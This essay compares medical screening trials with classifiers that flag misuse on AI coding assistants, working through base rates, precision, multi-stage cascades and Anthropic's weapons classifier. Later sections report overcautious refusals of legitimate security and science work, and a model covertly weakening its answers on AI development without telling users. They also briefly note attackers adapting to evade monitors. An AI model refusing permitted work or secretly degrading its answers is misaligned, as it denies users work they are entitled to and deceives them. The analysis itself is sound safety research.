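The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' work without missing more cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women randomly divided into two groups. Two radiologists read each examination in the control group, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, but radiologists were supposed to read the images themselves before looking at the marks.

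The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported those results a year later.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
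| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of a call-back | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, and it did. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but that could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

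Radiologists, not the AI, made the final decisions. The AI marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was obviously false. They called back only 39% of these women. Calling back the other 400 or so could have increased the number of false positives by half.

The radiologists could also see the risk scores before they decided. Hernström and colleagues wanted to use the tendency that Wolfe and colleagues had found in searches for rare targets. They hoped that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images, where cancers are rare, and look harder at high-risk ones.

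The extra cancers in the AI group are hard to interpret. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers. But counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, the AI group had about 420 and the control group 355. Chance may explain part of this gap of 65. The rest must be cancers that AI helped to find earlier, and some of these might never have come to light without it.

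The types of cancer found provide some evidence about overdiagnosis. AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But more than half of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says the overall pattern suggests "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That may be right, but later screening rounds would provide better evidence. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the number found in the control group should catch up in those rounds, and the tumours should be larger when found.

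This ambiguity also affects recall, which in the trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Harmless cancers count as successes when the screen finds them but never as misses when it doesn't, so finding more of them can raise measured recall.

Some false alarms in the German study came from examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. There were 154,891 such examinations in the group that had AI support. Radiologists called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, a precision of 1%. Automatically clearing every examination tagged as normal would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm and missed 20 cancers at that screen. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's. However, their study was not randomised, because radiologists chose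 when to use the AI.

### A blood test with few false alarms

Galleri, a blood test made by GRAIL, looks for fragments of tumour DNA. It covers more than 50 kinds of cancer, most of which have no screening test of their own, and predicts where in the body the cancer is. GRAIL designed it to have a very low false positive rate.

In the first PATHFINDER study, which *The Terminator* criticises, the test flagged 92 of roughly 6,600 people, and 35 of those 92 had cancer. Its precision was 38% and its false positive rate about 0.9%. Interim results from the larger PATHFINDER 2 study, in *European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress 2025*, cover 23,161 people over 50 whom researchers had followed for a year. The test flagged 0.93% of them, with a specificity of 99.6% and a precision of 61.6%. There were about 80 false positives. At the false positive rate of American tomosynthesis, there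 would have been about 1,800.

Galleri's weakness is that it misses many cancers. Its overall recall was 51.5% in an earlier validation study, described in *Understanding the Landscape of Multi-Cancer Detection Tests*, that compared people known to have cancer with people without it.

| Stage at diagnosis | Cancers that Galleri detected |
|---|---:|
| I (small and local) | 16.8% |
| II | 40.4% |
| III | 77.0% |
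| IV (spread to distant organs) | 90.1% |

The test is therefore best at finding cancers that can no longer be caught early. In PATHFINDER 2, GRAIL put recall for all cancers at about 40%, so the test found 133 cancers and missed nearly 200. Just over half of the new cancers it found were at stage I or II.

Galleri's recall of 40% and false positive rate of just under 0.4% give a likelihood ratio of roughly 110, slightly higher than the 90 of the coding screen in the running example. Nearly all of the difference between Galleri's precision of 62% and the coding screen's 0.9% comes from the base rate. About one person in 70 in PATHFINDER 2 had a cancer diagnosed within a year, while the running example has one malicious session in 10,000. Screening for 50 cancers at once raises the base rate. A test for a single rare cancer with the same error rates would mostly flag healthy people.

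The NHS-Galleri trial tested whether screening with the Galleri test benefits patients. It randomly assigned about 142,000 people in England, aged 50 to 77, to standard care with or without three annual Galleri tests. The main goal was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, across 12 types chosen in advance. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.14), which means the tested group had about as many late-stage diagnoses as the other group.

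A secondary result was better, with stage IV diagnoses of those 12 cancers falling by 22% in the second round and 26% in the third, according to Clinical Lab Products' *Galleri multi-cancer blood test reduces stage IV diagnoses*. In a statement from NHS-Galleri, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, called this reduction clinically meaningful because the outlook for many cancers is so much worse at stage IV. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research countered that the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify", quoted in Ground News' *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'*.

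If stage IV diagnoses fell and the combined total did not, stage III diagnoses probably rose. Swanton interprets this to mean that the test caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. That is plausible, but a secondary result deserves less confidence when the main one has failed. Only a comparison of deaths could show whether the test saves lives, because a change in stage doesn't guarantee that anyone lives longer.

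*The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* estimates that testing everyone in England aged 50 to 77 each year would produce about 100,000 false positives annually. English doctors already make 2.98 million urgent referrals for suspected cancer a year, and 94% of those patients turn out not to have it. An extra 100,000 investigations would add less than 4%, which the paper judges worthwhile if cancer deaths fell by 10%. The increase is relatively small, but a false positive from a blood test may be harder to resolve than one from a mammogram. A mammogram shows the radiologist which spot needs a biopsy, whereas someone with a positive blood test and clear scans may not know whether the cancer is absent or just too small to see.

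### Choosing whom to scan for lung cancer

The precision of lung cancer screening has risen mainly because programs limit who is scanned and what counts as a positive scan. The American National Lung Screening Trial, published in 2011, enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 30 years and had not quit more than 15 years earlier. Half had three annual low-dose CT scans, and the others had chest X-rays. CT reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20%, preventing about one death for every 320 people screened. But 24% of the CT scans were positive, and 96% of those were false positives.

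Everyone in the trial was at high risk compared with the general public, but some were at much higher risk than others. Kovalchik and colleagues (2013) divided the participants into fifths by their predicted risk of dying from lung cancer. Screening produced 1,648 false positives for every death it prevented in the lowest-risk fifth, compared with 65 in the highest. The scanner was the same, so nearly all of the difference came from the higher base rate. Scanning the lowest fifth is hard to justify, even though a few of its members would benefit.

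The other change was to the definition of a positive scan. The trial had counted any solid lump at least 4 mm across as positive. Later American rules, called Lung-RADS, raised the minimum to 6 mm for a first scan and gave more weight on later scans to whether a lump was new or growing. Pinsky and colleagues (2015) applied these rules to the trial's old scans.

| | False positive rate | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
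|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First scan, trial's rules | 26.6% | 93.5% | 3.5 |
| First scan, Lung-RADS | 12.8% | 84.9% | 6.6 |
| Later scans, trial's rules | 21.8% | 93.8% | 4.3 |
| Later scans, Lung-RADS | 5.3% | 78.6% | 15 |

The new rules removed about three-quarters of the false positives on later scans but missed about 15 more cancers in every 100. The additional misses may be less harmful than they seem, since many of those patients would have another scan a year later, when a small tumour might still be treatable.

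NELSON, a trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, measured the volume of each lump. If a lump was of uncertain size, the patient had another scan a few months later to see whether it had grown. This second test worked because tumours grow and most harmless lumps don't. Only 2.1% of scans led to a referral, and 43.5% of the people referred had lung cancer. Over ten years, screening reduced lung cancer deaths among men by 24%.

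### Overdiagnosis and the dispute over benefit

Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever knowing about them. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It counts as a true positive in both precision and recall, because the biopsy correctly shows cancer, but the patient may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that do them no good. Nobody can tell which patients have been overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate the number by comparing how many cancers doctors diagnose in screened and unscreened groups.

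Overdiagnosis grows with age, since older patients have less time left for a slow cancer to cause trouble. *Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that a prostate cancer found by screening would otherwise have gone undetected for at least 15 years. It was 16% for men screened at 50, 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. Wales doesn't routinely invite women over 70 for mammograms, because there is no evidence that screening them reduces deaths.

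Experts disagree about how often breast screening leads to overdiagnosis and how many lives it saves. An independent panel in Britain reviewed the trials in 2012 and estimated the effects of inviting 10,000 women to regular screening for 20 years from the age of 50. It estimated that screening would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer and that 129 of the 681 cancers diagnosed would be overdiagnosed, so three women would be treated needlessly for each death prevented. The panel thought the programme worth continuing.

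Gøtzsche and Jørgensen (2013) were much less favourable in their Cochrane review. They estimated that if 2,000 women were invited to screening for ten years, one would avoid dying of breast cancer, ten would be treated needlessly, and more than 200 would suffer significant distress from false alarms.

The two reviews used largely the same trials, but the British panel estimated that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20%, and the Cochrane review estimated 15%, partly because it gave more weight to the trials it considered properly randomised. The Cochrane review also assumed more overdiagnosis, about 30% compared with the panel's 11% to 19%, which depends on whether one counts cancers over a lifetime or only during the screening years. A ten-year horizon also leaves out deaths that screening prevents later.

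A weakness of both reviews is that their trials began decades ago. Treatment has improved since then, so finding a cancer early may now save fewer lives than it did. Imaging has improved too, so screening could now save more lives, or it could just find more harmless cancers. A new trial that withheld mammograms from half its participants would be difficult to run in countries that already offer them to everyone.

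False alarms matter less in this dispute than the low precision of mammography might suggest. By the British panel's figures, screening prevents one death for about every 16 cancers diagnosed. If screening found all 16, the Welsh precision of 27% would mean about 43 false call-backs per death prevented, and the American precision of 6.9% would mean about 215. This calculation is crude because it combines data from different countries and periods. Most people would probably accept 215 women having a worrying week and an extra scan to save one life, but they might feel differently about three women, or ten, losing a breast unnecessarily.

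Low precision can therefore be acceptable when the next step is cheap and harmless and finding a true case early does a lot of good. Calling back a 55-year-old after a mammogram seems to meet both conditions, if the British panel is roughly right. Screening an 80-year-old man for prostate cancer does not meet the second, because over half of the cancers found would not otherwise have been detected within 15 years. Galleri shows that high precision does not make up for a lack of benefit from finding cases early.

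### Where the comparison with malicious users fails

The arithmetic of base rates is the same for coding assistants as for medicine. If mammography's error rates applied to coding sessions and one session in 10,000 were malicious, precision would be about 0.1%, or some 900 false alarms for every real case. Some of the remedies also apply, such as adding a second test that takes few resources, checking less often and concentrating on groups with a higher base rate.

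The biggest difference is that a biopsy gives a nearly definitive answer, so a doctor can treat a weak flag as a reason to look further. Coding screens, like the polygraph, have no such follow-up test. A reviewer at an AI company can read the rest of the conversation, look at the account's history or ask the user to explain. Any of these may help, but none settles whether the person asking for an exploit has permission to use it.

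Biopsies also help researchers measure how often the screen is wrong. Hernström and colleagues could count false positives because pathologists had examined tissue from the women whose results were in doubt, and Gommers and colleagues could count misses because Sweden registers its cancers. An AI company may never hear about an attack that its screen missed. Even if the victim discovers the break-in, the evidence may not show whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

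Tumours don't adapt to the test. Radiologists can publish the 6 mm limit for lung scans without changing how tumours grow, and an error rate measured in one year should be a good guide to the next if the patients and equipment stay much the same. Repeat scans in the NELSON trial worked for the same reason. But an attacker who learns that a company is watching an account can behave well for three months or open a new account.

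A woman who has a mammogram chooses to risk a false alarm for a chance that the test will save her life. A programmer whose session is wrongly blocked gets almost nothing in return, because the screen mostly protects strangers. Two hundred false alarms per life saved might be a fair exchange in both cases, but the programmers have more reason to object, and they can take their work to a competitor with a looser screen.

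## Expected precision and false alarms in a coding assistant

If one coding session in 10,000 is malicious, published error rates imply that only about 2% to 8% of the sessions a classifier flags would be malicious. That share would be 14% to 45% if one session in 1,000 is malicious, and below 1% if one in 100,000 is. These estimates are rough because they combine error rates measured on test sets with assumed base rates, but they are low enough to rule out some responses to a flag.

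### Three classifiers at three base rates

Kramár and colleagues measured Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall at 91.4% on short attacks and its false positive rate at about 0.3% on ordinary coding prompts. If it screened a million sessions at those rates and 1,000 were malicious, it would flag 914 of the malicious sessions and 2,997 of the 999,000 benign ones, so its precision would be 23% (914 of 3,911 flags). If only 100 of the sessions were malicious, it would flag 91 of them and about 3,000 benign ones, for a precision of 3%.

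The table shows the same calculation for Kimi K3 and the Iris Cyber Probe, using the error rates that Alfano and colleagues measured. Each cell gives the number of correct flags out of all flags in a million sessions.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 malicious | 1 in 10,000 malicious | 1 in 100,000 malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary coding | 91.4% | 0.3% | 914 of 3,911 (23%) | 91 of 3,091 (3.0%) | 9 of 3,009 (0.3%) |
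| Kimi K3, isolated cyber requests | 57.6% | 0.13% | 576 of 1,875 (31%) | 58 of 1,357 (4.2%) | 6 of 1,306 (0.4%) |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 5% setting, ordinary coding | 92.5% | 0.56% | 925 of 6,519 (14%) | 93 of 5,692 (1.6%) | 9 of 5,609 (0.2%) |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 1% setting, ordinary coding | 72.7% | 0.09% | 727 of 1,626 (45%) | 73 of 973 (7.5%) | 7 of 907 (0.8%) |

The base rates are per session, but the tests of Gemini and Kimi K3 used single prompts. Their rows are therefore calculated as if each session were one prompt that the classifier judges once. The Iris rows use per-session false positive rates, but their recall comes from a different set of conversations.

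The best results in the table are also the least certain. Kimi K3's false positive rate comes from a single flagged request, and its precision in the middle scenario could be anywhere from 0.8% to 19%. The Iris probe's 0.09% comes from three flagged sessions, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 19%. Gemini's rate is much better established because Google had far more ordinary coding prompts. (The unrounded rate of 0.25% would raise its precision to 27% in the high scenario and 3.5% in the middle one.)

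The two Iris rows show that, in the middle scenario, switching from the 5% setting to the stricter 1% setting removes about 4,700 false alarms per million sessions but misses 20 more attacks. The switch is worthwhile if a missed attack does less than 235 times as much harm as a false alarm. A company that believed a missed attack did more harm than that would keep the 5% setting, even though over 98% of its flags would be wrong.

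### When some of the users work in security

The Gemini estimate above assumes that all benign sessions are ordinary coding, where the classifier rarely makes mistakes. On benign security prompts, its false positive rate was 14.09%. Suppose that 2% of benign traffic is security work and the rest is ordinary coding. In a million benign sessions, Gemini then wrongly flags:

- 2,818 of the 20,000 security sessions
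- 2,940 of the 980,000 ordinary ones

The overall false positive rate is 0.58%, nearly twice the rate for ordinary coding. About half of all false alarms come from 2% of the traffic. Precision drops from 23% to 14% in the high scenario and from 3% to 1.6% in the middle one.

Other classifiers have the same problem. One of the probes in the Google paper came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. The probe flagged only 0.1% of ordinary coding prompts and 5.37% of benign security prompts, while catching 90.3% of short attacks. The table compares this probe with the two larger Gemini models on the same mixed traffic.

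| Classifier | Overall false positive rate | Share of false alarms from security work | Precision, 1 in 1,000 | Precision, 1 in 10,000 | Precision, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58% | 49% | 14% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33% | 41% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.21% | 52% | 31% | 4.2% | 0.44% |

The AlphaEvolve probe has the best precision here, but it missed 32% of attacks that built up over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. The 2% share of coding traffic that is legitimate security work is an assumption, because no company appears to have published its own figure.

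If the errors are independent, someone who does security work in five sessions a week has a 53% chance of at least one false alarm from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a week. An ordinary programmer with as many weekly sessions has about the same chance, 54%, over a year.

### False alarms per day

No company seems to publish its daily number of coding sessions, so the daily volume here is estimated from user counts. OpenAI reported 5 million weekly Codex users in June 2026. At five sessions a week each, as in the estimate of the base rate, they would run about 3.6 million sessions a day. The table applies the published error rates to that volume and shows how many people would be needed to review the false alarms, if each alarm took five minutes and each person worked eight hours a day. OpenAI has not published error rates for its own checks, so the table's figures are not estimates of what happens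 on Codex.

| Screen | False alarms per million sessions | False alarms per day | Reviewers needed per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mixed traffic | 5,800 | 20,600 | 214 |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 5% setting | 5,600 | 20,000 | 208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary coding only | 3,000 | 10,700 | 112 |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 1% setting | 900 | 3,200 | 33 |

In the middle scenario, about 357 of each day's sessions would be malicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag 326 of them, and reviewers would have to find those among more than 20,000 false alarms. A company of OpenAI's size could afford 214 reviewers, but only about one in 64 of the sessions they saw would be malicious. People searching for rare targets tend to miss them, so the reviewers would miss some of the 326.

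The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the volume of benign traffic. With 20 million weekly Codex users, the later figure from 虎嗅, there would be about four times as many false alarms, even if the number of attackers had stayed the same.

### What production flag rates imply

If Fable 5's flag rate at launch was close to Anthropic's upper limit of 5%, the safeguards flagged about 50,000 sessions in a million. If 100 of those million sessions were malicious, at most 0.2% of the flags were correct. Using the rough upper limits worked out earlier for the flag rates of Fable 5.1 (2%) and Fable 5.2 (0.8%), the maximum precision is 0.5% and 1.25%, respectively. All three maximums would be higher if the actual flag rates were lower.

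The launch figure also includes fallbacks on biology and chemistry, and Anthropic expected many false positives in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Benchmark questions aren't asked with malicious intent, so all those refusals were false positives if judged by intent.

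If only a fifth of the flags at launch concerned cybersecurity, the cybersecurity flag rate was about 1%. The ceiling on precision in the middle scenario would then rise from 0.2% to 1%, which is still low.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before, and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. This is weak evidence that actual precision was low. The two percentages would match if nearly all interventions were false positives, but they would also match if correct flags had fallen by the same proportion, or if the company was using the two terms loosely.

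Part of the improvement came from a change in Anthropic's policy, which now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Many requests that the old classifier blocked on purpose are no longer blocked, so the 60% does not measure how much better the classifier has become at telling attackers from defenders.

### What developers complain about

In April 2026, Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports on its public GitHub issue tracker of apparently harmless work being treated as a policy violation. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises a story in The Register, links the reports to a new classifier on Claude Opus 4.7. Users said the classifier had blocked prompts in Russian, structural biology calculations and teaching material for cybersecurity labs. Some had Anthropic's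 approval for security work, but the system did not recognise their exemption when they used the API.

Fable 5 drew similar complaints in June. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that users could trigger the safeguards with their first message. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, filed one of the bug reports. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

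OpenAI's Codex also drew complaints between May and July. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, describes interrupted sessions, hidden responses and flagged accounts among security professionals, system administrators and game designers. On 9 July, a faulty update made the tool's safety check treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. Programmers upload code very often, so until someone fixed the update, it could have raised the false positive rate far above any rate measured in June.

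These complaints are useful evidence of what gets blocked, but very weak evidence of how often. Suppose Claude Code had 4 million weekly users in April, each running five sessions a week, and its classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of sessions. That would be about 257,000 false alarms in the month, or more than 8,000 for every report on GitHub. Most people who hit a false alarm presumably reword the request and carry on. A rise in reports could reflect a worse classifier, more users or news coverage of where to complain.

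The loudest protest over Fable 5 concerned a restriction that Anthropic expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The model was going to deliberately weaken its answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, and people objected to the secrecy much more than to the number of requests affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised within a day or so and made the restriction visible.

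Anthropic has generally accepted that its safeguards block too much. It promised at launch to reduce false positives, but its July classifier increased them, and they fell only with Fable 5.1 in September. Axios wrote that the September changes addressed a major criticism from developers. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 still hands penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities to Opus models, which means security workers still bear much of the burden.

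Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model, to defenders it had vetted.

### The precision each response needs

B is the harm that acting on a correct flag prevents, and C is the harm that acting on a wrong one causes. The ratio of B to C determines how precise flags must be to justify each response. The ratios below are guesses, chosen to show how much the required precision varies. The last column compares the required precision with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mixed traffic, which is 14%, 1.6% or 0.16%.

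| Response to a flag | Assumed ratio of B to C | Precision needed | Base rates at which Gemini reaches it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Log it for later analysis | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | All three |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | All three |
| Refuse the request | 200 to 1 | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Have a person review it | 100 to 1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Ban the account | 1 to 4 | 80% | None |
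| Report the user to the police | 1 to 19 | 95% | None |

Logging reduces the user's privacy somewhat but does not interrupt any work. It prevents nothing by itself, so its value depends on whether anyone uses the logs.

Anthropic calls a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal", but the attacker gets an answer too, so a fallback may prevent less harm than a refusal. The table is based on the assumption that this matters less than the reduced inconvenience to innocent users. If the weaker model could do everything the attacker wanted, a fallback would prevent no harm, so it would not be justified at any level of precision.

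Fallbacks and refusals are also much less useful when a flag comes late, but the delay matters much less for a review or a ban. The Iris probe's first flag came late in 28% of harmful conversations.

The main burden of human review is the reviewer's time. At five minutes a session, finding one real case takes about 37 minutes in the high scenario, five hours in the middle one and 53 hours in the low one. Five hours seems reasonable for finding someone who is planning a break-in. Fifty-three hours might be justified for the most dangerous requests, but not for every flag.

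Banning an account requires far better evidence. A banned attacker may open another account, so in the table a wrong ban is assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one prevents. In the middle scenario, a company that banned every account Gemini flagged would ban about 63 innocent customers for each attacker. To reach the 80% precision at which bans break even, with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only one benign session in about 44,000. Showing that a classifier was that good would take about 131,000 benign test sessions without a false alarm, roughly four times as many cases as in Google's largest benign test set.

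A police report could get an innocent penetration tester searched or arrested, and the company would find it hard to undo the damage. At the assumed 95% threshold, the permitted false positive rate is about one in 208,000. No published classifier comes close to that, so a company should not ban or report anyone because of a single flag.

The ratios for fallbacks and refusals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a correct refusal prevents 2,000 times as much harm as a wrong one causes, instead of 200, refusing is worthwhile even when only one session in 100,000 is malicious. If blocked attackers nearly always succeed with another company's model, the ratio might be 20, and refusing would be justified only in the high scenario. The conclusion about bans is much less sensitive to such errors. Even if a correct ban did ten times as much good as a wrong one did harm, banning would need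 9% precision to be worthwhile, which Gemini reaches only in the high scenario.

### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.6% precision on mixed traffic, in the middle scenario, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Precision |
|---|---|---:|
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 14% to 0.16% |
| Independent checks in each session | 1 to 50 | 1.6% to 0.06% |
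| Security work as a share of benign traffic | 0.5% to 10% | 2.4% to 0.5% |
| False positive rate on ordinary coding | 0.1% to 1% | 2.4% to 0.7% |
| False positive rate on security work | 5% to 25% | 2.3% to 1.1% |
| Recall | 100% to 50% | 1.7% to 0.9% |

The base rate affects the result most, changing it by a factor of nearly 90. A company can work to reduce its false positives, but the base rate is the assumption it can do least to change.

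Lowering only one of the two false positive rates has a limited effect, because the other group still produces false alarms. If Gemini had no false positives on ordinary coding, its precision would still be only 3.1%, because false alarms on security work would outnumber the attacks it caught by about 31 to 1.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable. With 50 independent checks per session, Gemini's error rates would lead to a false alarm in about 14% of ordinary coding sessions and nearly every security session. These figures are close to the worst case, because errors on the same project tend to repeat and so fall in fewer sessions. A developer can also avoid most of these false alarms by setting the threshold on whole sessions, as Alfano and colleagues did for the Iris probe.

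If attackers adapted until Gemini caught half of their attacks, precision would fall only from 1.6% to 0.9%, but missed attacks per million sessions would rise from 9 to 50.

At least one session in about 160 would have to be malicious for more than half of Gemini's flags on this mixed traffic to be right. That rate is more than six times the base rate in the high scenario, which already assumes that nearly all misuse goes undetected.

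## Screening in stages

A screen can reach a much higher precision with several tests in sequence than with one test alone. Developers often arrange them as a cascade. The first test has high recall, takes little compute, and runs on all the traffic. The second takes more compute and runs only on the requests the first one flags, and a person may review those that the second also flags. The base rate on the product doesn't change, but each later stage handles a group in which misuse is more common than in the one before.

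### How the errors combine

A session stays flagged only if every stage flags it, so the rates multiply:

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here r₁ and f₁ are the first test's recall and false positive rate on all traffic, and r₂ and f₂ are the second test's rates on the sessions the first escalated. A third stage adds a third factor to each line.

Take the running example of a million sessions, 100 of them malicious. Suppose a probe escalates 95% of the malicious sessions and 5% of the benign ones. A language model reads those and flags 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the benign ones. A reviewer then confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. (All six rates are assumptions.)

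| Stage | Malicious sessions still flagged | Benign sessions still flagged | Precision | Malicious sessions lost here |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 5 |
| Language model | 86 | 500 | 15% | 9 |
| Reviewer | 77 | 25 | 75% | 9 |

The single screen in the running example catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 sessions. After two stages, the cascade catches about four fewer attacks but wrongly flags about 9,500 fewer sessions. After all three stages, the cascade's false positive rate is about 1 in 40,000. In Google's main comparison of single classifiers, the lowest false positive rate on ordinary coding prompts was 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which is about 40 times as high.

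Screening in stages lowers recall because each stage can miss attacks that no later stage can recover. This is why the first test needs such high recall. The five attacks the probe misses never reach a more capable stage.

Whether a stage is worth the attacks it misses depends on the response. The language model clears about 5,200 innocent users for each attack it misses, which is worthwhile for nearly any response. The reviewer clears only about 56. We assumed earlier that a missed attack does 200 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, so waiting for the reviewer to agree before refusing would do more harm than good. The reviewer is worthwhile for bans, because we assumed that a wrong ban does more harm than a missed attack. A company can therefore refuse requests that the language model flags and ban users only after a person has confirmed the case. Even then, precision would be 75%, slightly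 below the 80% we assumed bans need.

### Why the second test needs its own measurements

The 1% in the example is the language model's false positive rate on escalated sessions. Developers more often measure a classifier's false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and using that rate in the formula can give a far too optimistic answer.

Suppose the language model wrongly flags 1% of benign sessions, or 9,999 in every million sessions screened. If the probe also flags these sessions, all 9,999 will be among the 49,995 benign sessions it escalates. The model's false positive rate on escalated sessions is then 20%, and the cascade's precision is 0.9%. The probe saves a lot of computation but doesn't prevent any of the model's false alarms.

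Real cascades probably fall between these extremes, because escalated traffic contains far more security work than ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 14% of benign security prompts. At that rate, the language model in the example would flag about 7,000 benign sessions instead of 500, and precision would be 1.2%.

Testing on escalated cases also takes fewer labels. When misuse is rare, the probe's false positive rate is almost the same as its escalation rate, which a company can count without labelling anything. Only the second stage's false positive rate needs labelled cases. If that rate is 1%, estimating it to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 benign escalated sessions. Estimating the combined rate of 0.05% directly, to the same relative precision, would take about 192,000 benign sessions from ordinary traffic. The escalated sessions would be harder to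 label, though, because they are the ones experts disagree about.

### Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, describes the best-documented cascade in production. The cascade screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for coding or cyberattacks. Its error rates can't be applied to coding requests, because penetration testers routinely ask for exploits as part of their work, while few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent.

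Its predecessor, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had no stages. It used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and either could block an exchange, so a single false alarm was enough to stop an innocent user. A prototype built for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai. A later version, with rules covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

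The new system starts with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at each token. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. Scoring every token gives the probe thousands of chances to be wrong in a long reply. To keep a single odd token from raising an alarm, the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens.

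If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and reply together. The final score combines both results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, so zero means even odds. With a threshold of zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 would give a combined score of 0.65, and the system would block an exchange that the classifier alone would have cleared. Because the second stage uses both scores, the formula for two separate tests applies only if r₂ and f₂ describe the combined decision.

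The researchers ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what reached it. Anthropic compares this to passing a doubtful request to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

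Anthropic also calls 0.05% an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%, but that comparison is shaky because the earlier figure is a share of conversations, the new one is a share of queries, and the rules differed. When Cunningham and colleagues put their own version of the old design into production with rules on all four kinds of weapon, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third.

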